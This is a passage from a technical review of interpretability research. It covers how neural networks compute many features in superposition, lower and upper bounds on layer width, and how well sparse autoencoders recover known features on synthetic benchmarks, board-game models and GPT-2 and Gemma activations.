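The absolute-value network shows that training can find shared circuits, but it doesn't show how many functions a layer could compute in this way. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) answers this question for a logical task by designing the weights. The network receives n features that are each 0 or 1, with at most k of them on, and must make the AND of every pair readable. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious design uses one neuron for each.

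Their design connects each of m neurons to a random set of inputs. Every connection has a weight of 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron's activation is the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if none are on. The readout for the AND of inputs i and j averages the activations of all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose ten neurons connect to both input 1 and input 2, and one of the ten also connects to input 7. If only inputs 1 and 2 are on, all ten neurons have an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If only input 1 is on, all ten are at zero. If inputs 1 and 7 are on, the neuron that connects to both has an activation of 1, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0. If inputs 1, 2 and 7 are all on, the average is 1.1. Averaging dilutes the false signal because the other nine neurons do not connect to input 7.

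To compute the AND of every pair of inputs, each pair must share enough neurons, but few of those neurons should also connect to any particular third input. Hänni and colleagues make each connection with probability log²n/√m. On average, log⁴n neurons then connect to both inputs in a given pair, and log⁶n/√m connect to all three inputs in a given triple. The fraction of a pair's neurons that also connect to a given third input is therefore log²n/√m, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. With a slightly looser bound on the error, they conclude that a width of order log⁸n/ε² is enough to read every AND to within ε.

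This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it may be smaller than that number only when there are enormously many inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂n)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. If the error is 0.1 and the unknown constant is 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs (author's arithmetic). The theorem describes how the width grows, but it is of little use for estimating the width of a realistically sized network.

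Inputs that are themselves in superposition need a wider layer. The network can first read each input along its own direction and then apply the random connections. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can combine them. The readings contain interference, and keeping it small raises the sufficient width to about √n/ε², up to powers of log n. (The paper's abstract gives the larger figure of n^(2/3) for this task, an exponent that also appears in its result for deep circuits.)

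Small reading errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with error-correction layers, which push each reading back towards 0 or 1. They outline a proof that a network of width about n^(2/3)k² can compute a logical circuit of n gates per layer and almost any depth, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

The error limit ε matters for this kind of repeated computation. If we required only that some threshold separate a feature's on cases from its off cases, the two could lie arbitrarily close together. Hänni and colleagues show that for some pairs of such features, no single further layer can make their AND separable by a threshold.

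### Computing takes more width than storing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing n′ Boolean features takes at least about √(n′ log n′) neurons if the same architecture must be able to compute any member of a large family of tasks. Storing that many features takes only about log n′ dimensions when few are active at once.

Each problem in their main family is defined by an ordered list of n′ pairs of inputs, and the network must output the AND of each pair in that order. The architecture is fixed, so different lists need different parameter values, and the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists. Reordering the outputs alone gives n′! lists, so the parameters need at least log₂(n′!) bits, which is of order n′ log n′. A network with a fixed number of m-by-m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits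 per weight holds only of order m² bits, so m must be at least of order √(n′ log n′).

For a million outputs, log₂(n′!) is about 18.5 million bits. With two square weight matrices and eight bits per weight, the network must have a width of at least about 1,075 (author's arithmetic). The bound also implies that a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features from such a family.

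The proof makes no assumption about the activation function, but it relies on fixed depth, fixed precision and ordered outputs. Without a required order, the lower bound is weaker. The bound still holds if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Shi and colleagues add that the fraction must be measured over inputs in which both members of a listed pair are on. A network that always output zero would be correct on most other inputs with two active features.

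Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the minimum, with a width of order √n′ log n′ and a constant number of layers. It is exact when at most two inputs are on, and errors don't build up when one such network feeds another. For inputs that appear in only a few pairs, they assign each output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs of a pair send their signals to the pair's channel, where a bias of −1 and a ReLU compute the AND. Channels overlap a little, which creates small false signals, so a further step averages over each channel to remove them. Inputs that appear in many pairs would fill too many channels, so the design gives each of them its own reusable code, much as Hänni and colleagues do.

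The limit of two active inputs is restrictive. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the resources needed by about k2ᵏ log n, and k2ᵏ is 10,240 for k = 10.

The counting argument behind the minimum width does not apply to Hänni and colleagues' construction, because computing every pairwise AND is a single fixed function and the parameters do not have to specify which function to compute. Their width can therefore be below the minimum. For 1,000 inputs in superposition, their √n is about 32, while the minimum of √(n′ log₂ n′) for the 499,500 pairs is about 3,075 (author's arithmetic, leaving out constants and hidden logarithms).

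The readout also accounts for some of the difference. Getting a particular ordered list of ANDs from the all-pairs network requires an added readout with m weights for each of the n′ outputs. Those n′m weights can encode which pairs to report and in what order. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to share the m dimensions of the next layer, which rules out a separate readout of that size. They make a related point about an earlier version of the all-pairs construction, in which neither the inputs nor the outputs were in superposition.

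These designs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. According to later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, Adler and Shavit report that output channels appear in small networks trained by gradient descent. Researchers have argued at length about whether a network trained on another task computes in superposition at all.

### Fifty neurons and 100 ReLUs

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions. It was a test case for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts. The network receives 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps them to 100 nearly perpendicular directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. The 50 neurons read from this space and add their outputs back to it, and the transpose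 of that matrix produces the final output. The target for each feature xᵢ is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection carries the input through the 1,000-dimensional space unchanged, so the neurons seem to have only the ReLU left to compute.

The baseline, called the naive solution, computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has a mean squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected it might differ from computation in superposition, because their network's solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than it should.

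Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to an accident of the architecture. The 100 directions are not exactly perpendicular, so what comes back through the residual connection is x plus some interference. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling this interference. In effect, their target is

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

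where M is the difference between the identity matrix and the table of overlaps between the directions. Each output's target therefore contains small amounts of the other inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain network with 50 neurons directly on this target, which let them change M or remove it. With the original kind of M, they reproduced the earlier results. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its loss immediately returned to the naive level. This rules out the possibility that mixing only helped training find a solution that also works on the clean task.

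The gain also depended on the scale of M. When Bhagat and colleagues drew the entries of M at random and increased their scale from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell until the scale reached about 0.03, then rose. The neurons' input and output weights lay mostly in M's top 50 directions. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by hand from a factorisation of M. These weights beat the naive loss too, but by less than the trained network did, so the mechanism remains partly unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

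A short calculation shows why training on squared error does not favor sharing neurons when M = 0 (author's derivation). Suppose only feature j is active, with a positive value t. The network has no biases, so its hidden activations are t times a fixed vector aⱼ, and its output is t times W_out aⱼ. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the 100 vectors aⱼ. For a perfect network, W_out A would equal the 100-by-100 identity matrix. But with 50 neurons, W_out A has rank at most 50, so, as in the linear reconstruction model, its squared differences from the identity add up to at least 50. The naive solution already reaches this minimum. Other weights can beat it only when features are active together, which is rare when they are sparse.

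The same calculation helps explain the gain from mixing. With M in the target, W_out A has to approximate I + M instead of the identity. The identity is equally large in every direction, so any 50 directions are as good as any others. I + M is larger in some directions than in others, so a network can use its 50 neurons for the largest directions and leave a smaller error in the rest. The absolute-value model avoids the problem differently. The calculation applies only to a linear output, and this model has a ReLU on its outputs, which removes negative interference.

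### Changing the loss

The results so far show that squared error does not reward sharing on this task, but they leave open whether 50 neurons can serve 100 features. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained on the fourth power of the error. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, which gave two active features per input on average. Under squared error, one error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of size 0.5. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as sixteen. The fourth power therefore favours small errors on many outputs over large errors on a few.

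With squared error, the network again served half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it served all 100 about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error, and it would be 1 if half the features had no error and the other half all had the same error. For exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds. So every other exponent they tried above 2 had the same effect as the fourth power.

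The trained weights form a simple code. The input weights fall into two separate groups, near 0.34 and −0.02. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has a large weight. Each codeword contains five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature is active and positive, it turns on its codeword neurons, and the ReLU removes its small negative effect on the others. The output weights are close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the best linear approximation to an inverse.

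To check that the codewords identify the features, the researchers took the activations that one feature produces and placed them on another feature's codeword neurons. In every pair with codewords of equal length, the largest output then belonged to the feature whose neurons they had used. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and only three numbers: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the output weights. Its loss was just 13% above that of the trained network:

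| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained input weights, pseudoinverse output weights | 1.15 |
| Trained codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed codewords and three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codewords and three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the features exact, constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |

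The best designed codewords have five neurons each and small overlaps, and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. They work as well as the trained codewords, so the exact choice of neurons for each feature seems to matter little as long as the overlaps are small. The remaining gap comes from variation in the weights, which the researchers only partly understand. For example, neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights.

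This is good evidence of computation in superposition, but the shared code is not better by every measure. The comparisons in the table use the fourth-power loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report squared errors for each feature, but only on inputs where that feature is positive, which leaves out its false readings. The network also outputs only about 0.81 of the correct value, because smaller outputs cause less interference. This is close to the expected value. Assuming that one feature is active, the output weights are a scaled pseudoinverse, and the false readings are spread evenly over the other 99 outputs, the fourth-power loss is smallest at 0.82 of the correct value. At that setting, the total squared error is about 40% higher than the naive solution's (author's arithmetic), so training on squared error would tend to avoid the shared code.

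The code resembles the random connections of Hänni and colleagues in that each feature uses a small set of neurons and the sets overlap little. But the trained network computes continuous ReLUs instead of ANDs, and it has only one layer and no error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe concurrent work by Gibson, in which a small network that had to identify the active inputs also learned a binary code. In a network ten times as large, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, they again found evenly spread errors, but they did not check whether it used the same code.

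### Readable features that the network may not use

A layer can make new features readable without any training. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer with random weights and no biases is wide enough, a suitable linear readout can recover the AND of any pair of sparse inputs with small error.

To read the AND of two inputs, one takes the average activation of the neurons where both inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracts the average for the neurons where the signs differ. Suppose the weights come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and no other inputs are on. If only one input is on, both groups average about 0.40, so the difference is zero. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. The averages are then about 0.80 and 0.33, for a difference of 0.47 (author's arithmetic), and dividing by 0.47 gives a reading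 of 1. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out in a wide layer. They also change the scale of the reading, so the full proof assumes that the activations entering the layer have roughly constant length.

This is a problem for anyone who uses probes (readouts trained on a layer's activations) to find out what a network computes. If a probe can predict "in French and about sport", the network may have learned to compute that combination, or the layer may contain it only because its neurons mix their inputs nonlinearly. Hänni and colleagues suggest that such mixing could explain Marks's observation that probes can find the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models. The XOR of two features is their sum minus twice their AND, so a probe can read it whenever both features and their AND are readable. Hänni and colleagues advise the same caution about features that sparse autoencoders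 find.

The theorem does not guarantee that every probe will succeed, because it constructs the readout from known weights, while a real probe has to learn its readout from a limited number of examples. Training the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network would show how much of its success does not depend on the network's training. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's value in the activations and check whether later computations change as expected. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's codeword test does this.

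### Holding features over time

A recurrent network, which updates the same hidden state at every time step, may have to share its dimensions between features from different moments. Shi and colleagues call this temporal superposition. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied it in small networks that had to output each input after a fixed delay. The task only requires storage, but the number of values to store grows with the delay. With n features and a delay of τ steps, the state may have to hold n(τ + 1) values at once, because it must distinguish a feature that arrived now from the same feature one step ago.

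A linear recurrent network multiplies its hidden state by the same matrix at each step, so a feature enters along one direction and moves to another at every step. The readout should respond to a feature only at the step when it is due. If the readout has a ReLU, the network can keep features that are not yet due pointing away from the readout direction, so their readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. Trained networks came close to this arrangement, with feature directions that spiral round and reach the readout direction at the right step. Networks with a ReLU in the recurrence itself can also suppress features that are no longer needed.

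With two hidden dimensions, the networks that Sharma and colleagues analysed held five features with no delay, arranged in the familiar pentagon. They held three features with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only one with a delay of three or more. Counting a feature's value at each age separately, the networks held five, six and six values in the first three cases (author's arithmetic), so they gained longer memory mostly by holding fewer features. They tended either to keep a feature for the whole delay or to drop it entirely. Depending on the sparsity, between about 8% and 54% of the trained networks showed the geometries in the analysis, so these are selected solutions and not what training usually produces.

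## Do sparse autoencoders recover features that are known in advance?

Sparse autoencoders only sometimes recover known features, and they can rebuild a layer's activations fairly well without doing so. On synthetic data with 3,200 true directions, three designs found almost none of them and a fourth found 99.9%. On more realistic synthetic data, the best design detected common features fairly well, but less accurately than simple supervised classifiers.

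### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the toy model's compression of n feature values into m activations. It receives only the activations, expands them into a longer list of numbers called latents, and rebuilds the activations from the few latents that are not zero. For an activation vector h, the latents z and the reconstruction ĥ are

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc),

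ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent and a candidate for a feature direction. Together, the columns form the autoencoder's dictionary. In the basic version, σ is the ReLU and the loss for one activation vector is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The left-hand term measures reconstruction error, and the right-hand term pushes latents towards zero. Researchers usually fix the columns of W_dec at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

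The penalty also makes active latents too small. Suppose one feature is active with value x and a latent has exactly the right direction. The loss (x − z)² + λz is smallest at z = x − λ/2, so the latent is too small by λ/2 (author's arithmetic). Later designs instead control L0, the average number of active latents. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. Matching pursuit has no separate encoder and repeatedly chooses the latent that best fits the part of h not yet reconstructed.

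Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. Bricken and colleagues then used them on their one-layer language model, and by 2024 researchers had trained them on large models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The early synthetic tests were easier than these later applications. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) point out that such tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, while autoencoders for language models often have 32 to 256 times as many latents as dimensions.

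### A large benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. The directions are nearly perpendicular, and a typical feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15. Individual features are active on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs, and about 34 are active at a time.

Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, which represent hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. The researchers also added weak random correlations between features. Every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. The benchmark has no curved features, which a later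 section discusses.

The researchers trained five designs with 4,096 latents each on 200 million samples and scored the resulting dictionaries on two metrics. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosines between their directions, ignoring sign. The F1 score measures whether a latent is active on the same inputs as its closest feature. It combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's activations for which the latent is also active), and is 1 only if both are perfect.

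The best design, the Matryoshka autoencoder described below, had an F1 of about 0.88, well short of a perfect 1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly to each other. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found MCC values between 0.56 and 0.79 in a later set of 35 autoencoders trained on the same benchmark.

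The features were still readable despite interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes (here logistic regression) on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. The probes had a large advantage, since the labels identified the feature to detect and each probe could use the best threshold for its feature. But their accuracy shows that a single linear readout could detect each of these features, and the autoencoders did not learn readouts of that quality.

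Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders and their training limit feature recovery, since the usual objection that real features may not be linear does not apply here. Their choice of width also limits recovery, because an autoencoder with 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features separately, and mixing some of them lowers its squared error. They chose this width because they expect an autoencoder for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

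### A harder test without hierarchy

Korznikov and colleagues removed this mismatch. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made each feature active independently with probability 0.00625, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. They set the autoencoders' target L0 to 20, which is about the number of features active at a time.

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible but untested. The result is still surprising because the true number of active features varied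 between inputs, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can accommodate that variation.

The autoencoders had the right size, but stronger interference makes this test harder than the large benchmark in one respect. When k active features have value 1, the typical false reading for an absent feature is √(k/m). In the benchmark this is about 0.21, so an absent feature hardly ever reads above 1. Here it is about 0.45, and around 40 absent features would read above 1 on a typical input, twice the number of active features (author's arithmetic). An encoder that reads each feature along its own direction would therefore often select the wrong latents. TopK's success shows that the true directions can still be learned.

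Korznikov and colleagues also tested features whose frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Rare features matter very little for reconstruction under this distribution, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations and the most common 43% for nearly 99% (author's arithmetic).

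*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a still worse result from a toy model with 64 dimensions and 500 features, 50 of which affect the output. In 24 training runs, autoencoders recovered none of these 50 features, even when a cosine of 0.3 counted as a match. This result is difficult to interpret because 500 random directions in 64 dimensions would almost always include one with a cosine above 0.3 to any given feature (this report's calculation). The result therefore probably depends on which latents the test counted, as well as on how closely their directions matched the features.

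### Why reconstruction can succeed without recovery

An autoencoder with thousands of latents can combine different ones for each input, and some combination will often fit well even if no latent matches a feature. At the scale of Korznikov and colleagues' test, the best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. If 20 such steps all worked equally well, they would leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. A dictionary of random directions could therefore explain roughly 90% of the variance if the encoder searched for a good combination (author's arithmetic).

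This estimate assumes a better search than a standard encoder can perform, and later steps would work a little less well. It still shows why an explained variance of 0.67 with 20 active latents is weak evidence of recovery. It also helps explain the results for matching pursuit, which searches in this way. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same 16,384 features into fewer dimensions, the other designs explained less variance, but matching pursuit explained more, while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit used accidental overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction.

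### Absorption and splitting

Autoencoders can also fail on features that are easy to read, because a dictionary of wrong features can be sparser than the true one. Suppose "animal" has direction a and "dog" has direction d, where a and d are perpendicular unit vectors. A cat produces the activations a, and a dog produces a + d, since every dog is an animal. The true dictionary has one latent for each feature, so both latents equal 1 on dogs and the sum in the sparsity penalty is 2.

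Suppose instead that the dog latent has the direction (a + d)/√2 and the animal latent is active on every animal except dogs. The dog latent alone, with a value of √2, now reconstructs a dog exactly. This is as accurate as before, but the penalty's sum on dogs falls from 2 to about 1.41. An ordinary encoder can do this, because the animal latent can compute ReLU(a·h − d·h), which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog (author's example).

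This failure is called absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature. Someone who looked at the animal latent's strongest activations would see only animals and might label it "animal", then conclude that a picture of a dog contained no animal because the latent was inactive. If dogs are 10% of animals, the latent has perfect precision but only 90% recall.

An L0 that is too small can force absorption even without a sparsity penalty. When a TopK autoencoder with k = 1 reconstructs a dog, the true dictionary gives a squared error of 1 and the absorbing dictionary gives zero. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly. A larger L0 removes this reason for absorption, but the spare active latents can respond to interference. In the large benchmark, raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, and no L0 gave a near-perfect F1.

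Feature splitting is a different failure, in which several latents divide up one feature. A wide autoencoder might have separate latents for poodles, terriers and hounds but none for dogs in general. Each of these latents may be meaningful, so splitting can be hard to distinguish from finding more specific features that the network uses.

### Mixing correlated features

When an autoencoder has too few latents, a latent for one feature can include part of another feature that often occurs with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are either 0 or 1. Feature 1 is present on 20% of inputs, feature 2 on 10%, and both on 8%. If the autoencoder has only one latent and no ReLU, the best direction for that latent is the first principal component.

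The variances of the features are 0.16 and 0.09, and their covariance is 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. The principal component makes an angle θ with feature 1, where

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.06 / (0.16 − 0.09),

so θ is about 30 degrees. Tilting the latent towards feature 2 reduces the squared error by 38%, from 0.09 to about 0.056. Its cosine with feature 1 is still 0.87, so it would count as a match under a threshold of 0.8. If the features were independent, the covariance would be zero and the latent would not tilt at all (author's arithmetic).

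The same pressure exists when an autoencoder has enough latents but L0 is too small for it to use them together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations in their benchmark, explained variance rose for nearly every design and F1 fell slightly. The effect was small, probably because hierarchy and overlap between directions already caused larger errors.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

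Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to keep general features from being absorbed into specific ones. Their latents form nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. In the large benchmark, the groups were the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The loss is the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors, plus any sparsity penalties.

In the animal example, suppose that the smallest group contains only the animal latent. If this latent does not fire on dogs, the group reconstructs none of a + d, and the squared error is 2. If it fires with value 1, the error is 1. Minimizing the smallest group's error therefore favors keeping the animal latent active on dogs, even though a later latent could represent dogs more efficiently.

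However, the design can mix features, because a small group has few latents. If the animal latent has to reconstruct dogs by itself, its best direction tilts towards the dog feature. The tilt is about 6 degrees if dogs are 10% of animals and 32 degrees if they are half (author's arithmetic). Whether the design's benefits outweigh this mixing depends on the features.

Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1 in the large benchmark despite relatively poor reconstruction, and they kept this lead in most of the variations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, including one with deeper trees. They did worse at low L0, apparently because many of their latents almost never fired. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, which had no hierarchy, they did about as badly as BatchTopK.

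Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), who introduced the design, also trained it on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They reported that it had less absorption than other autoencoders and did better on sparse probing and concept erasure, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to see whether they identify a concept. Concept erasure turns off the latents linked to a concept and measures whether that removes the concept and leaves others intact.

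Matryoshka autoencoders may have only a small advantage over ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders on measures other than absorption. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares the two with about 16,000 latents. Probes that used a single latent had accuracies of 0.768 for Matryoshka and 0.767 for BatchTopK. On RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one fact about a subject without changing others, they scored 0.731 and 0.729. Both differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties.

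### Known facts in trained networks

Board games offer an intermediate test case between synthetic data and ordinary language models. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on small language models that had been trained on lists of chess or Othello moves. The lists did not include board positions, but the researchers could calculate the position after every move and check whether latents corresponded to facts such as "there is a knight on F3". They measured how well the best single latent detected each fact, and how much of the board they could reconstruct from latents that detected facts with high precision. The autoencoders found many board facts but did not perform as well as linear probes.

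The activations in this test come from a trained network, so their statistics are more realistic than those of a synthetic benchmark. But the researchers know the state of the board, not the features the network uses to represent it. The network might represent a square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. An autoencoder that recovered those features would do badly on a test for colours.

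In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reduced this problem by first checking that their chosen features could control the network. They studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". Earlier work had identified the parts of the model that perform this task. Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the names first appear.

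They then built a supervised dictionary from average activations. The vector for "the other name is Anna", for example, is the average activation on sentences with that property minus the average on all sentences. To edit the name, they subtracted its vector and added the vector for the new name. More than 80% of the time, the model gave the same answer as when they substituted activations from a sentence that had the new name.

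Autoencoders gave less precise control. Those trained only on sentences of this kind could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name "Anna", but only by changing several latents. Those trained on general web text often required changing 32 or more. The autoencoders also split binary attributes across many more than two latents, most without a clear meaning.

Makelov and colleagues identified another failure, which they call feature occlusion. One part of the model represented both the repeated and the non-repeated name, and both affected the model's output, but the autoencoders found many latents for individual non-repeated names and few for repeated ones. The vectors for the non-repeated names were slightly longer. When the researchers shortened them, the autoencoders found more latents for the repeated names. A toy model reproduced both occlusion and splitting.

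### Comparing trained and random autoencoders

When the features aren't known in advance, researchers can at least check whether a trained autoencoder does better than one with random parts. Korznikov and colleagues built three such controls. In the first, they fixed the latents' directions at random and trained only the encoder. In the second, they fixed the encoder's weights at random and trained the latents' directions and thresholds. In the third, they let the directions change but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

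These are their results for BatchTopK autoencoders in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160 and averages over three training runs:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random directions, fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
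| Random encoder, fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In another test, a language model described each latent, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted when the latent would fire. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the one whose directions stayed near their random start scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained autoencoders and that current tests cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

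The trained autoencoder has a larger advantage than this summary suggests, because different controls do well on different tests. One control matches it on RAVEL but is clearly worse on probing, while another comes closest to it on probing but is clearly worse on RAVEL. In the researchers' significance tests, across designs, layers and two language models, the trained autoencoder was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

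The controls also learn more than their names imply. Probing depends on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, so a control with fixed directions can still learn what matters for probing. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, a typical cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is only 0.02 (author's arithmetic). Latents constrained in this way cannot match most features exactly, but they can still contain a substantial part of them. The control with a random encoder is harder to dismiss. It kept about 62% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over chance in probing with one latent (author's arithmetic).

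Makelov and colleagues used a similar baseline on their editing task, and autoencoders trained on the task's sentences did much better than versions with fixed random directions. Korznikov and colleagues found the same on RAVEL, where trained directions scored 0.72 and fixed random ones scored 0.55. Learning the directions clearly improved control over the model in both experiments. The disagreement is mainly about the looser baseline, in which training could partly change the directions.

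Makelov and colleagues' autoencoders trained on web text did no better than the fixed random directions. However, the random control had an advantage because its encoder had learned from the task's own sentences, and the researchers did not tune their autoencoders thoroughly. The result may therefore be a less serious failure for the usual way of training autoencoders than it looks.

Other controls show that the choice of measurement matters. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* counts the latents that affect a model's output. A trained autoencoder had 328 such latents, and replacing its directions with random ones reduced the count to 225. Replacing its encoder with a random one increased the count to 3,040, because almost every latent then fired. A higher count is therefore not evidence of a better dictionary.

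*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a test of 15 dictionaries on a model trained on images of the sky. All 15 influenced the model more than random directions did, but 13 did worse than a difference in means, the vector found by subtracting the average activation on one group of inputs from the average on another. Results varied so much between training runs that a single run would have been uninformative, and reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries did well.

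### Which scores track the truth?

Chanin audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard benchmark for autoencoders on language models. He repeated each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores as autoencoders trained, and compared the scores with known features in the synthetic benchmark. Two of the tests, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), failed badly. Both turn off latents linked to a concept and measure how classifiers for that concept and others change.

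SAEBench measures concept erasure with two tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). When the tests turned off 500 latents, both scores fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, as if training made the autoencoders worse. On synthetic data, at the usual setting of ten latents, TPP had almost no correlation with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely latents match the true features. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 50 or more latents, SCR correlated negatively with MCC. Earlier gains on these two tests, including those of Matryoshka autoencoders, are therefore weak evidence of better features.

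Sparse probing did better. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of concept. But accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, while their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two autoencoders can therefore get the same probing score even if one has recovered the true directions much better.

The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. It separated very different autoencoders but was still unreliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants three times each, and on several other tests a different variant scored best in each set of training runs. Published improvements based on one run and a small score difference may therefore be noise.

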